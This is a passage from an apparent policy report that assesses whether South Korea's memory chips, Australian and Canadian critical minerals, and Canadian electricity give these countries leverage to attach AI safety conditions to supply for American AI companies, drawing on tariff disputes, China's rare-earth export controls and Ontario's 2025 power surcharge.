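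The US Supreme Court struck down many of the original tariffs in February 2026, and the administration began rebuilding them under a different law. On 25 November it proposed new tariffs on fourteen economies over alleged excess manufacturing capacity. 정 (2026), in *美, 과잉생산 관세...한국 15% 상한 유지 25% 인상 가능성 열어둬*, reports that the administration kept the 15% ceiling for South Korea but might raise the rate to 25%. Japan, the European Union, Taiwan and Switzerland got the same ceiling, so memory chips are unlikely to explain South Korea's. The proposal leaves out chips, but also cars and steel, because another trade law already covers all three.

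Washington has been less accommodating about Korean factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix used to have standing permission to install American equipment there, but the United States replaced it with yearly approvals at the end of 2025. SK Hynix wanted to expand its plant in Dalian, which makes flash memory for storage. Revenue from the expansion would have helped to pay the roughly $45 billion cost of two plants that its subsidiary Solidigm was to build in New York State.

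*US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, an opinion article in Asia Times (Lee, 2026), reports that the Commerce Department was reluctant to approve the equipment because it might increase or upgrade production in China. By early December Solidigm had dropped the New York project, and SK Hynix still had no licences. Investment of $45 billion in the United States had not won an exception to American export controls.

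### Processors and data centres

South Korea has done better with the AI companies. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised to supply South Korea with 260,000 processors by 2030, for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. That month Samsung also signed a letter of intent to supply memory for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, according to *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026).

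In July 2026 President Lee Jae Myung met the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Broadcom in San Francisco. He asked them to take a larger part in South Korea's AI investment plans, according to The Korea Times' *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs, calls for greater roles* (2026). *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026) reported that Korean and foreign companies announced partnerships worth $950 billion. South Korea also plans to invest 550 trillion won, roughly $400 billion, in data centres by 2029.

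Memory clearly helped to bring the executives to the meeting. Ramage expected them to use it to seek better access to Korean memory (*What the San Francisco AI Summit Means for U.S.-Korea Tech Cooperation*, 2026), and Cherney and Yang linked the new partnerships to the shortage of chips and computing capacity (*South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit*, 2026). But Nvidia makes its money by selling processors, and Korean companies are rich customers. South Korea probably got earlier or larger deliveries than it would have without its memory chips, though it is harder to say that Nvidia acted against its own interests.

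South Korea does not appear to have ever tied its memory supply to a safety demand. The president's San Francisco declaration called for AI to develop in a more responsible and human-centred way. It also promised that South Korea would be a trustworthy supplier and provide AI infrastructure reliably, according to 송 (2026), in *'샌프란 AI 선언' 이 대통령 "韓, 대체 불가 AI 공급망 핵심국가로 도약"*. A threat to withhold memory would undermine that promise, which South Korea is using to attract investment.

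### Why South Korea is unlikely to withhold memory

Korean memory factories use American equipment and design software, so the foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict where their products are sold. In September 2024 the American official Alan Estevez told a conference that Korean companies should supply HBM to the United States and its allies rather than to China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. That December the United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea.

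Under these restrictions, Chinese labs cannot openly buy the newest Korean HBM, so a Korean safety condition would apply mainly to American labs. China is also developing its own HBM. *What China's HBM Catch-Up Should Teach Korea* (Castro and Kim, 2026) cites reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT is progressing faster than many people in Seoul expected. American officials could therefore argue, with some justification, that a cut in Korean supply would help China.

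South Korea also depends on the United States for protection against North Korea. The United States stations about 28,500 troops in South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons and relies on the American nuclear deterrent. In the 2025 fact sheet, the United States reaffirmed both commitments, and South Korea agreed to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030. A South Korean government would have to be very worried about AI to risk this alliance over how an American company tests its models.

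Economic retaliation could also be severe. Semiconductors made up 43.8% of South Korea's exports in June 2026, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea Wants the Full AI Stack. Canada Can Help*. The United States could tax them, withhold equipment, or delay the processors that South Korea needs for its data centres. China could act against Korean factories there if a condition affected Chinese buyers. AMRO, an economic research office for East and Southeast Asia, describes China as a major market and an important production base for Korean chipmakers.

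The companies would resist as well. SK Hynix listed shares in New York in July 2026 and plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for the year. It has spent years using its reliability to persuade customers to sign long contracts. Samsung and SK Hynix might comply with a government order, but they would then have a strong reason to build more factories abroad, where a future order would have less effect.

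### Whether scarcity has raised South Korea's bargaining power

Several researchers are more optimistic. Draudt-Véjares and Lee argue that South Korea gains leverage by making itself hard to replace within the American AI industry, though they expect this to bring bargaining power rather than control. In *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Harold (2025) counts South Korea's ability to control inputs to the AI supply chain among the country's strengths. According to the Asia Times article, the US government is harming companies whose investment and cooperation it needs.

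The best evidence for this view may be that the United States has repeatedly threatened chip tariffs but does not appear to have imposed a broad one on Korean memory. American data-centre builders would pay much of the cost of such a tariff, at a time when memory is already scarce and expensive. This gives South Korea some protection even if its government never makes a threat, just as Toshiba's American customers helped to protect the company in the 1980s.

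But scarcity has also led the United States to make new demands. In July an industry source said that the United States wanted a share of Korean chipmakers' large profits (Lee, 2026, *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'*). In November American trade officials complained about Korean industrial policy, citing the two companies' share of more than 70% of the DRAM market. In early December President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, on companies that did not build factories in the United States.

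South Korea has answered these demands with arguments and investment. On 29 November, President Lee defended government support for the chip industry (Yi, 2026, *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*). His trade ministry said it would keep its industrial policies while defending the 15% ceiling. Neither seems to have suggested that South Korea might sell less memory.

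The shortage has greatly strengthened Samsung and SK Hynix in negotiations over prices, deposits and the length of contracts. There is much less evidence that it has changed the American government's behavior. The American demand for local factories could weaken South Korea's position over time, since the Korean government would find it harder to withhold HBM made in the United States. But SK Hynix's Indiana plant will only package HBM, so it would still need memory layers from elsewhere, probably South Korea.

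### The AI Basic Act and other safety policies

South Korea also pursues AI safety through its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act combines support for the industry with safety duties for high-risk AI and transparency rules. Developers of the largest models, measured by the computation used in training, must assess and reduce risks, and large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea. This gives the government a legal channel to foreign AI companies that does not depend on memory chips. However, the act puts little financial pressure on frontier labs, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won (a little over $20,000) and the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

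South Korea also hosted an international AI summit in May 2024 and was a founding member of the network of government AI safety institutes that the United States announced there. Anthropic voluntarily signed an agreement with the Korean science ministry to work on AI safety when it was expanding its office in South Korea and seeking customers and partners there.

An opinion article in The Korea Times suggests that South Korea and other middle powers should bring the United States and China together to slow the AI race. The proposal relies on these countries' ability to convene talks without appearing to seek dominance. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, sees a related opportunity in certification and audits. If the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about AI, a technically capable third country might gain influence by checking them. Both proposals avoid the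 risk of retaliation, but they require China to accept South Korea as impartial even though it hosts American troops and supplies the memory for American AI.

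## Critical minerals: China's export controls and the position of Australia and Canada

Critical minerals are those that a government judges essential and at risk of supply disruption. Since 2023, China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium, rare earths and several others, mostly during disputes with the United States over tariffs and chips. In 2025 the United States withdrew some of its own measures, partly to get these supplies back, which makes China's controls the best evidence that a supplier can change a great power's policy. Australia and Canada also produce critical minerals, and both have signed supply agreements since 2025, but neither controls refining to the extent that China does.

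### The rare-earth shortage of 2010

The rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium, go into the strongest permanent magnets, and adding a little dysprosium or terbium keeps these magnets working at high temperatures. Hard drives, cooling fans and the motors inside chipmaking machines use these magnets.

In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands. Japanese importers soon reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped, and Japan released the captain within days. China denied ordering a halt, and researchers still disagree about whether the customs data show one. China was also pressing Japan in other ways, so the release is weak evidence that a halt in rare-earth shipments influenced Japan's decision.

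China had also cut its export quotas for all customers by about 40% that year, which caused a wider shortage. Some prices rose more than tenfold by mid-2011. Manufacturers learned to use less, Japan financed the Australian miner Lynas, and in 2014 the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against the quotas at the World Trade Organization. Prices had collapsed long before the ruling. China had lost some customers, but the low prices also bankrupted a competitor in 2015, Molycorp, which had revived the American rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass.

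### Gallium and germanium, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium. In December 2024, a day after new American restrictions on chips and high-bandwidth memory, it banned exports of both metals to the United States. The ban also covered antimony and superhard materials, and China introduced stricter checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

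China's export controls severely disrupted the germanium trade. Chinese exports fell by 79%, from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 in the same months of 2025, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's annual minerals summary. American imports fell by 67% in 2025. The European price rose from an average of $1,392 per kilogram in 2023 to $5,380 by October 2025.

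American imports of gallium, by contrast, more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to about 25,000 kilograms, although the ban was in force for most of the year. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) estimates that the average price rose by about 30%, to $580 per kilogram. Canada and Germany supplied 44% of these imports between 2021 and 2024, yet neither produced any gallium from ore. They were probably reselling Chinese metal or recovering gallium from scrap. A ban on exports to one country is hard to enforce when every other country can still buy the metal and resell it.

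Neither measure led the United States to relax its chip controls at the time. China kept the gallium and germanium ban as something to trade, and it became useful only in the 2025 negotiations.

### The rare-earth controls of 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The rule covered alloys, compounds and finished magnets as well as the metals, according to the American law firm Pillsbury. Some carmakers had to slow or stop production, according to the summary of *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

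China's export controls kept material inside the country, and by spring 2026 European buyers were paying about five times the Chinese price for dysprosium, terbium and gallium, according to the IEA. The usual price series gives no sign of a shortage. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston 2026) puts the average price of dysprosium oxide at $257 per kilogram in 2024 and $239 in 2025.

The United States retaliated in May by stopping sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July, after China agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster. The two countries had traded access to minerals for access to technology, although the deal mostly returned them to where they had been a few weeks earlier.

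On 9 October China announced much broader controls. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required a Chinese licence for goods that foreign companies made outside China and sold to one another. A foreign exporter would need one in any of these cases:

1. It had made magnets, sputtering targets (blocks of metal that chip factories use to deposit thin films) or parts containing magnets, and controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value.
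2. It had made such goods abroad from Chinese rare earths, using Chinese technology for mining, separating or recycling rare earths or for making magnets.
3. It was re-exporting listed materials that came from China.

The threshold was so low that a $1,000 motor would have needed a licence if it contained $1 of controlled Chinese rare earths. The normal American de minimis threshold is 25%. Exporters also had to give each customer a declaration of the Chinese content, and customers had to pass it on, so the obligation followed the material through the supply chain, much as it does with uranium.

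Under the planned rules, China would in principle refuse licences for military uses. It would decide case by case on materials for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or less or memory chips with at least 256 layers, and on materials for research on AI "with potential military uses". Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that these descriptions are almost identical to those in American controls on China. The IEA estimates that fully enforcing the expanded controls could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of everything made with the materials, so the actual loss would probably be much smaller.

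### What China obtained, and the renewal of November 2026

President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but after meeting President Xi in South Korea on 30 October 2025, he halved a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The United States also suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China suspended the October controls and the ban on gallium and germanium for about a year.

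The most revealing American concession was the suspension of the ownership rule, because the rule was part of American security policy and would have cut thousands of Chinese companies off from American technology. But the rule was only a month old, and China's broader rare-earth controls were even newer. China also promised to buy American soybeans. Each side mostly withdrew its latest escalation, and the United States kept its main restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

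On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension of the October controls was due to lapse, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. It gave no reason, but China and the United States were negotiating a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. On 24 November China also extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, to 27 January. In *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, a Chinese trade researcher said the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". It is at least as likely that China wanted the suspensions to expire during the talks.

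Two of the measures have stayed in force. Exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths that China put under control in April 2025 (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026), although China has given some exporters general licences that cover many shipments. The ban on sales to American military users also remains.

China meets all three conditions for leverage, at least for a few years. Buyers cannot quickly replace its heavy rare earths. It gives up very little in sales, since the United States imported only about $165 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025 (Johnston, 2026, *Rare Earths*), though it bought many more rare earths in finished goods. China can also withstand American retaliation better than any middle power, because it has a huge economy and its own nuclear weapons, and does not rely on American troops for its defence.

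### Why refining matters more than mining

China's share grows at each step from ore to magnet. It mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines over 90% of them and makes almost 95% of the permanent magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Two decades ago it made only about half the magnets.

As with silicon, geology explains little of China's dominance in mineral production. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) found that in 2023 China held between 20% and 52% of world reserves of the minerals compared, but produced up to 98% of the world's gallium.

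Rare earths occur together in the same ore, and they are hard to separate because they behave so similarly. A refinery dissolves the ore concentrate in acid and mixes the solution with an oily solvent that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others. It then repeats the step many times. If each step multiplies the ratio of two elements by a factor β, then after n steps:

final ratio = starting ratio × βⁿ

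If β is 1.5 and the two elements start in equal amounts, reaching a purity of 99.99% takes 23 perfect steps, because it requires a ratio of about 10,000 to 1. Real steps are imperfect, and the ore contains more than a dozen elements, so a refinery may need hundreds of tanks. Its engineers must keep them all in balance as the composition of the ore changes.

According to the IEA, a new refinery costs from 20% to more than 150% extra to build outside the leading producing country, and about 50% extra to run. Some equipment is barely available outside China. Only one non-Chinese supplier sells the equipment for grain boundary diffusion, a treatment that improves a magnet's performance, and it reportedly charges more than ten times as much as Chinese suppliers. Refineries also need sulphuric acid, which became scarce in 2026 after war in the Middle East disrupted sulphur supplies and China curbed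 its own acid exports.

Governments have so far financed mines more readily than the later stages. If all the announced projects go ahead, refineries outside China could handle about two-thirds of the rare earths mined outside China by 2035, but magnet plants could use only about a third. The IEA estimates that a diversified magnet supply chain would need about $60 billion of investment over ten years. A group of rich countries could afford that, but private investment is harder to attract because investors have to expect China to lower prices again, as happened to Molycorp.

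### What Australia and Canada hold

The table covers minerals used in chips, data centres or their equipment. Most production shares are USGS estimates for 2025, and the American import shares are for 2021 to 2024.

| Mineral and use | China | Australia | Canada | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths: magnets in hard drives, fans and motors | 69% of mining; over 90% of refining for magnets | 7% of mining | No mining | The United States mines 13%; other materials usually work less well |
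| Gallium: power and radio chips, lasers | 99% of primary production | None yet | No primary production | Silicon in some chips; indium phosphide in some lasers |
| Germanium: optical fibre, some chips | Largest producer | No significant refining | 17% of American imports | Belgium, with 41% of American imports; silicon in some electronics |
| Tungsten: chip wiring, cutting tools | 79% of mining | 1% of mining | No significant mining | Vietnam and Kazakhstan; molybdenum in some uses |
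| Tin: solder | 24% of mining | 4% of mining | No significant mining | Indonesia and Peru |

Australia mines 7% of the world's rare earths but has less control over the refined metal than that share suggests. Lynas mines in Western Australia but does most of its separation in Malaysia. In October 2025 an Australian producer, evidently Lynas, announced a new plant there for heavy rare earths. Australia could block exports of the ore, but Malaysia has more direct control over what comes out of the refinery. Chinese refineries process most of the ore that Australia mines for lithium, which is used in backup batteries for data centres.

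Australia's position in gallium depends on a plant that does not exist yet. The American company Alcoa and the Japanese trading house Sojitz plan to recover the metal at Alcoa's Wagerup alumina refinery in Western Australia. The American government has said it will invest in a plant there that would produce 100 tonnes a year, about five times what the United States uses. But China produced about 900 tonnes in 2025 and had the capacity to produce 1,600, so its unused capacity was seven times the planned Australian output. The economist Ian Lange, quoted in AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*, warned of oversupply in a market "so small it would crash".

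Canada's strongest hold is on germanium. Teck Resources recovers it from zinc ore at Trail in British Columbia and is North America's largest producer. The federal government was preparing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an expansion, according to SMM's *Canadian Government Funds Miner to Recover Germanium from Zinc Ore* (2026). Germanium goes into the optical fibres that carry data within and between data centres, so a shortage would matter to AI companies. However, some of the ore comes from a mine in Alaska, so if Canada withheld germanium from American buyers, the United States could withhold that ore. American buyers could also still get germanium from Belgium.

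Canada has more than 14 million tonnes of rare earths in known deposits but mined none in 2025. The United States has awarded money for tungsten projects in New Brunswick and Yukon under its defence production law. If those mines open, it will be partly because of funding from the country that Canada might want to influence.

Australia and Canada both mine copper, which transformers and power cables need in large amounts. The IEA expects world supply in 2035 to fall about 25% short of demand. But neither country mines more than a few percent of the world's copper, and buyers can get it from dozens of others.

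None of these minerals meets the first condition for leverage if only Australia or Canada withholds it. China's export controls change this to some extent, because when China refuses a licence, an Australian or Canadian supplier can become the only practical source for a few months or years, with much more bargaining power. But if Australia imposed a safety condition then, it would add to pressure that China had created, which would be very hard to justify to an ally.

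### Why small quantities are easy to stockpile

A buyer that expects a cut can store some minerals very cheaply. The cost of a stockpile is roughly:

cost = annual use × price × years of cover

The United States uses about 19,000 kilograms of gallium a year, which costs $11 million at the average import price of $580 a kilogram. The latest estimate of its annual germanium use, from 2021, is 30,000 kilograms, which would cost $123 million at the 2025 price. The United States imported about 100 tonnes of heavy rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025. Even if all of it were terbium, the most expensive, it would cost about $100 million at the usual quoted price, or $500 million at the much higher European price.

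The IEA estimates that stockpiling eleven high-risk materials would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year for all countries other than the leading supplier. Manufacturers can also easily absorb high prices, since tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. Chipmakers cannot protect themselves in the same way with lithography machines, because none can afford to stockpile several years' supply.

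Stockpiles only help if the buyer fills them before the supply stops. Japan and Russia, the only notable producers of primary gallium outside China, together make about nine tonnes a year, less than half of what the United States uses. The buyer also has to store the right product. A country without magnet factories gets little use from a reserve of terbium oxide, and much of the heavy rare earth that the United States imports arrives inside finished goods.

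China's restrictions have encouraged governments to stockpile critical minerals. The United States announced a reserve called Project Vault in early 2026 (USGS, 2026), and Canada has started a defence stockpile. A well-stocked buyer could ignore an Australian or Canadian threat to cut off supply for at least a year, which is probably long enough to find another supplier.

### The agreement between the United States and Australia

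Australia and the United States signed a minerals framework on 20 October 2025, eleven days after China announced its broadest controls. They had been negotiating for five months, according to CSIS's *Unpacking the U.S.-Australia Critical Minerals Framework Agreement*. The text, Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *United States-Australia Framework For Securing of Supply in the Mining and Processing* (2025), says that both governments intend to:

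- take steps within six months to provide at least $1 billion each for projects that will supply buyers in the two countries;
- speed up permits;
- protect their markets from unfair trade, including with price floors;
- strengthen their powers to review and deter sales of mineral assets on security grounds;
- set up a joint group to identify shortages and speed up deliveries.

The framework is not legally binding, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice. It contains no term about AI.

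Price floors are meant to prevent a repeat of Molycorp's bankruptcy. The government guarantees a minimum price and pays the producer the difference when the market price is lower:

payment = (floor price − market price) × quantity sold

In July 2025 the American defence department promised MP Materials, which now runs Mountain Pass, a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium. The market price averaged $69 that year. At that average price, the government would pay $41 per kilogram, or $41 million for every 1,000 tonnes.

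Grants can be better value than price support. The IEA calculated that price support raises a typical refining project's rate of return by 2.4 percentage points and costs the government $18 million a year, while an upfront grant raises it by 1.3 points for $3.5 million. Each point therefore costs about $7.5 million a year with price support and $2.7 million with a grant. But a grant does not protect the refinery if a competitor later floods the market.

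Producers also want offtake contracts, in which a customer agrees in advance to buy a set quantity. Sunrise Energy Metals plans a scandium mine in New South Wales and has agreed to sell a quarter of its output to the American arms maker Lockheed Martin for five years. In August 2026 the Pentagon promised the project a conditional $400 million loan, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon to invest $511 million in Australian rare earth mine* (2026). Sunrise says data centres also need scandium.

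### Australia's reserve and Canada's alliance

Australia is creating an A$1.2 billion Critical Minerals Strategic Reserve. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Critical Minerals Strategic Reserve* says the reserve will operate from the second half of 2026. It will begin with antimony, gallium and rare earths. The government will buy rights to minerals produced in Australia and sell them to meet demand, according to Creamer Media (2026), and a new law also lets it stockpile minerals. S&P Global's *Australia's miners seek price collar for rare earths in A$1.2 bil reserve* reported that miners have asked for more protection through a price collar, which would set a minimum and a maximum price.

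Canada launched the Critical Minerals Production Alliance during its G7 presidency in 2025. The alliance mainly matches Canadian projects with money and customers from friendly countries. A first round in October 2025 brought 26 investments and partnerships worth C$6.4 billion, with partners from nine countries including the United States, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada unlocks 26 new investments and partnerships with 9 allied countries* (2025). A second round in March 2026 added 30 more, worth C$12.1 billion, and a third has followed.

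The Canadian government has also agreed to buy graphite from Nouveau Monde Graphite's planned mine near Montreal, as has the Japanese battery maker Panasonic. The Government of Canada's *Canada secures 30 new critical minerals partnerships and unlocks $12.1 billion* (2026) presents the country as a supplier that brings stability to the market. Threatening to withhold minerals would damage that reputation, just as threatening to withhold memory chips would damage South Korea's.

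### Whether the agreements build leverage

Many of these mines and refineries would never open without foreign loans and guaranteed customers. Australia and Canada cannot withhold gallium or rare earths that they do not produce, so by financing new production, the agreements could give them something to bargain with in the 2030s. The non-binding framework leaves Australia legally free to add conditions later. Its reserve might even be useful for this, because a government that owns the rights to a mine's output can choose the buyer and write terms into the contract.

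The way mines are financed strongly discourages governments from withholding supply. Offtake contracts promise the minerals to particular customers years in advance, so a government that interfered would make its companies break their commitments. A mine that depends on an American loan or price floor would be in trouble if the United States withdrew its support during a dispute, and withholding supply would then hurt mostly the supplier. Tighter reviews of asset sales may also put off Chinese investors, the most obvious alternative source of money.

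Australia had its best chance to set terms before it signed, as Malcolm Fraser did with uranium in 1977. It used that chance to get investment and protection from Chinese competition, which were probably worth more to it than anything it could have obtained on AI. Canada's announcements emphasise defence, clean energy and manufacturing, and do not appear to attach any AI safety condition. Nothing suggests that either government asked for one.

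The clearest mineral rule that mentions AI is China's notice of October 2025. It applied to military uses, not safety, and China suspended it before the parts covering foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December. Its drafting is still a useful precedent for binding companies further down the supply chain. Rare earths pass through a refinery, a magnet factory and an equipment maker before they reach a data centre, so a condition in an Australian sales contract would normally bind only the first buyer. China tried to reach the others by making every later seller pass on a declaration and apply for a licence. A foreign company that ignored the rule could have lost access to Chinese materials, whereas Australia could threaten it only with the loss of a supply that most companies do not yet use.

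## Electricity and data-centre sites: Ontario's surcharge and its lessons

A grid has to receive electricity at almost the moment it is used, whereas a buyer can stockpile years' worth of gallium, so a country that exports power could hurt its customers within hours. The Canadian province of Ontario tested this in March 2025 by putting a 25% surcharge on electricity sold to three American states. It wanted relief from tariffs, not AI safety, and the surcharge lasted 29 hours. A country with plenty of electricity can also invite AI companies to build data centres on its own soil. This takes years to arrange, but it brings the data centres under the country's laws, which gives its government powers that exporting electricity does not.

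### The surcharge of March 2025

President Trump's tariffs on Canadian goods took effect on 4 March 2025. That day Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, wrote to the governors of New York, Michigan and Minnesota. He threatened a 25% surcharge on electricity exports if the tariffs persisted and said he would, if necessary, "shut the electricity off completely", according to Bloomberg's *Ontario to Impose 25% Export Tax on Power to Three US States* (2025). S&P Global reported that Ontario exported 12.6 terawatt-hours to the United States in 2024, including 6.75 to New York and 4.59 to Michigan.

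On 10 March the energy minister, Stephen Lecce, ordered the province's grid operator, the IESO, to start charging. In his letter for the Ontario Ministry of Energy and Electrification (2025), he set the surcharge at C$10 per megawatt-hour, or 25% of the electricity's average value, and promised to keep it until the threat of tariffs had gone for good. IESO's *Tariff Response Charge* (2025) gives the method:

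surcharge = megawatts exported in the hour × C$10

An exporter sending 100 megawatts to New York for an hour, at a price of C$40 per megawatt-hour, would owe C$4,000 for the electricity and C$1,000 in surcharge. The rule also covered power that reached the United States through Quebec or Manitoba, so exporters could not avoid it by rerouting power, the way Samsung got around Japan's controls by buying photoresist in Belgium. Ontario expected American buyers to bear the cost. But electricity traders decide hour by hour whether to export, and the surcharge wiped out the profit on any sale that would have earned them less than C$10 per megawatt-hour.

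On 11 March Trump said he would raise the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium, due the next day, from 25% to 50%, according to Associated Press' *Trump threatens, then cancels, double tariffs on Canada* (2025). American share prices fell. Ford and the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then spoke by phone and issued a joint statement, quoted by CBS News. Lutnick agreed to meet Ford in Washington on 13 March to discuss renewing the North American trade agreement, and Ontario suspended the surcharge.

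Ford also said that Lutnick had promised to bring the metal tariff back down to 25% (Malone, 2025, *Ford says Trump dropping plan to double steel, aluminum tariffs*). The White House confirmed the lower rate that afternoon. It took effect at midnight for Canada and every other country, "with no exceptions or exemptions" (Michigan Public, 2025). The IESO set the surcharge to zero but kept the rule, so the minister could bring the surcharge back with another letter.

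### What each side got

The United States got Ontario to drop its surcharge without lowering any tariff. In return, Ontario got a meeting and avoided a tariff increase that the surcharge had provoked. It avoided the increase only briefly, because in June 2025 Trump raised the metal tariffs to 50% for nearly every country, including Canada.

Ontario's surcharge raised far less than a further US tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium would have cost. Ontario exported about 26,000 megawatt-hours while the surcharge applied and collected about C$260,000, according to Jones (2025). The province had forecast C$300,000 to C$400,000 a day. Exports averaged roughly 900 megawatts over the 29 hours, compared with about 1,430 over the whole of 2024. The surcharge may have discouraged some sales, though exports also vary with the weather and prices. Canada sold the United States very roughly $17 billion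 of steel and aluminium in 2024. If those sales had continued unchanged, another 25 percentage points of tariff would have cost about $12 million a day, some forty times Ontario's highest forecast for the surcharge.

Ford could have raised the surcharge or cut the power, and a cut in cold weather would have hurt far more than the surcharge of C$10 per megawatt-hour. Even so, the episode is a clear example of a supplier failing to withstand retaliation. Trump did not need to find another source of electricity because he could target a product on which Canada depended more heavily. Ontario backed down the same day.

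### The threat of August 2026

Ford revived the threat after Canada walked out of trade talks on 21 August 2026 and the United States imposed 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. On 24 August he threatened to cut off electricity and critical minerals if the dispute got worse (Gillies, 2026, *Ontario's premier*). His possible measures also covered uranium, potash and oil (Syed, 2026, *Ford's threat to cut power to U.S. amid trade war, explained*).

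Two days later he said he couldn't do it alone, because other provinces export electricity too (Tsekouras, *'I can't do it alone'*, 2026). The provinces also have different interests. Alberta, which sells oil and gas to the United States, had refused in January 2025 to support a joint Canadian position that kept energy restrictions as an option. If a premier cannot count on other provinces of his own country, separate countries would probably find it harder still to withhold supplies together.

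The federal government instead chose ordinary tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods. Ontario does not appear to have cut any power by early December. Percival (2026), in *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*, reported that Canadian officials were hoping for a preliminary deal at the G20 summit in mid-December, while Trump was threatening to double car tariffs on 1 January.

### How much Canadian electricity reaches AI

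Canada exported 32.7 terawatt-hours of electricity to the United States in 2025, worth C$3.3 billion, and imported 22.1 terawatt-hours, according to the Canada Energy Regulator's *Market Snapshot* (2026). A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, so all of Canada's exports could supply fewer than four such sites. The United States imports about 1% of its power (BOE Report (2025)).

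Nobody seems to measure how much of the Canadian supply reaches AI data centres, and a grid mixes power from every source, so only a rough estimate is possible. Researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. If they took the same share of Canadian imports, they would use about 1.4 terawatt-hours a year, enough to run a 160-megawatt site. The true figure could be higher, because data centres' share of American electricity has grown since then, or lower, because Canada's main customers are in the Northeast and Michigan, far from the big data-centre clusters in Virginia and Texas.

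Drought has also weakened Canada's position. Statistics Canada's *Electricity generation from combustibles and renewables sharply increase amid another dry year* (2026), which counts trade slightly differently from the regulator, shows electricity exports falling from 73.1 terawatt-hours in 2016 to 32.1 in 2025. Canada imported more than it exported in four months of 2025. Quebec, once the largest exporter, sold 4.2 terawatt-hours and bought 7.4.

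American grids have adjusted to receiving less Canadian electricity. From January to August 2025, New York's net electricity trade with Canada was a quarter of its 2022 level, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. Northeast is relying less on electricity imports from Canada*. When Ford renewed his threat, New England's grid operator told Utility Dive that in typical weather it would expect higher prices rather than reliability problems. Extreme weather would be more dangerous. CSIS's *Consequences of U.S.-Canada Electricity Tariffs* notes that New England gets an average of 5% of its power from Canada over the year but depends on it far more at winter peaks.

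New power lines could make New England and New York City more dependent on Canadian electricity again. A 1,200-megawatt line from Quebec to New England opened in January 2026, and a line that opened in June can meet up to 20% of New York City's needs. But Ontario also depends on its neighbours. For summer 2026, IESO (2026) counted on up to 1,800 megawatts of imports from surrounding grids, some of them Canadian, and it was preparing for several nuclear reactors to close or stop for maintenance over the following year. If Ontario cut its exports, American states could refuse to sell it power when it ran short.

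### Uranium for American reactors

Canada supplies more of America's electricity through uranium than through its power lines. American nuclear operators bought 46.9 million pounds of uranium oxide in 2025, at an average of $58.46 a pound, according to EIA's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). Canada supplied 32% of that uranium, Kazakhstan 28%, Australia 15% and the United States 7%. Canada's share was about 15 million pounds, worth close to $880 million at the average price.

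American reactors generate about 780 terawatt-hours a year. If Canadian uranium fuelled 32% of that, it would produce about 250 terawatt-hours, nearly eight times Canada's direct exports of electricity. Applying the Berkeley laboratory's 4.4% again gives about 11 terawatt-hours for data centres. Some AI companies also buy power from particular reactors, as Amazon does from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, so a fuel shortage would concern them more directly.

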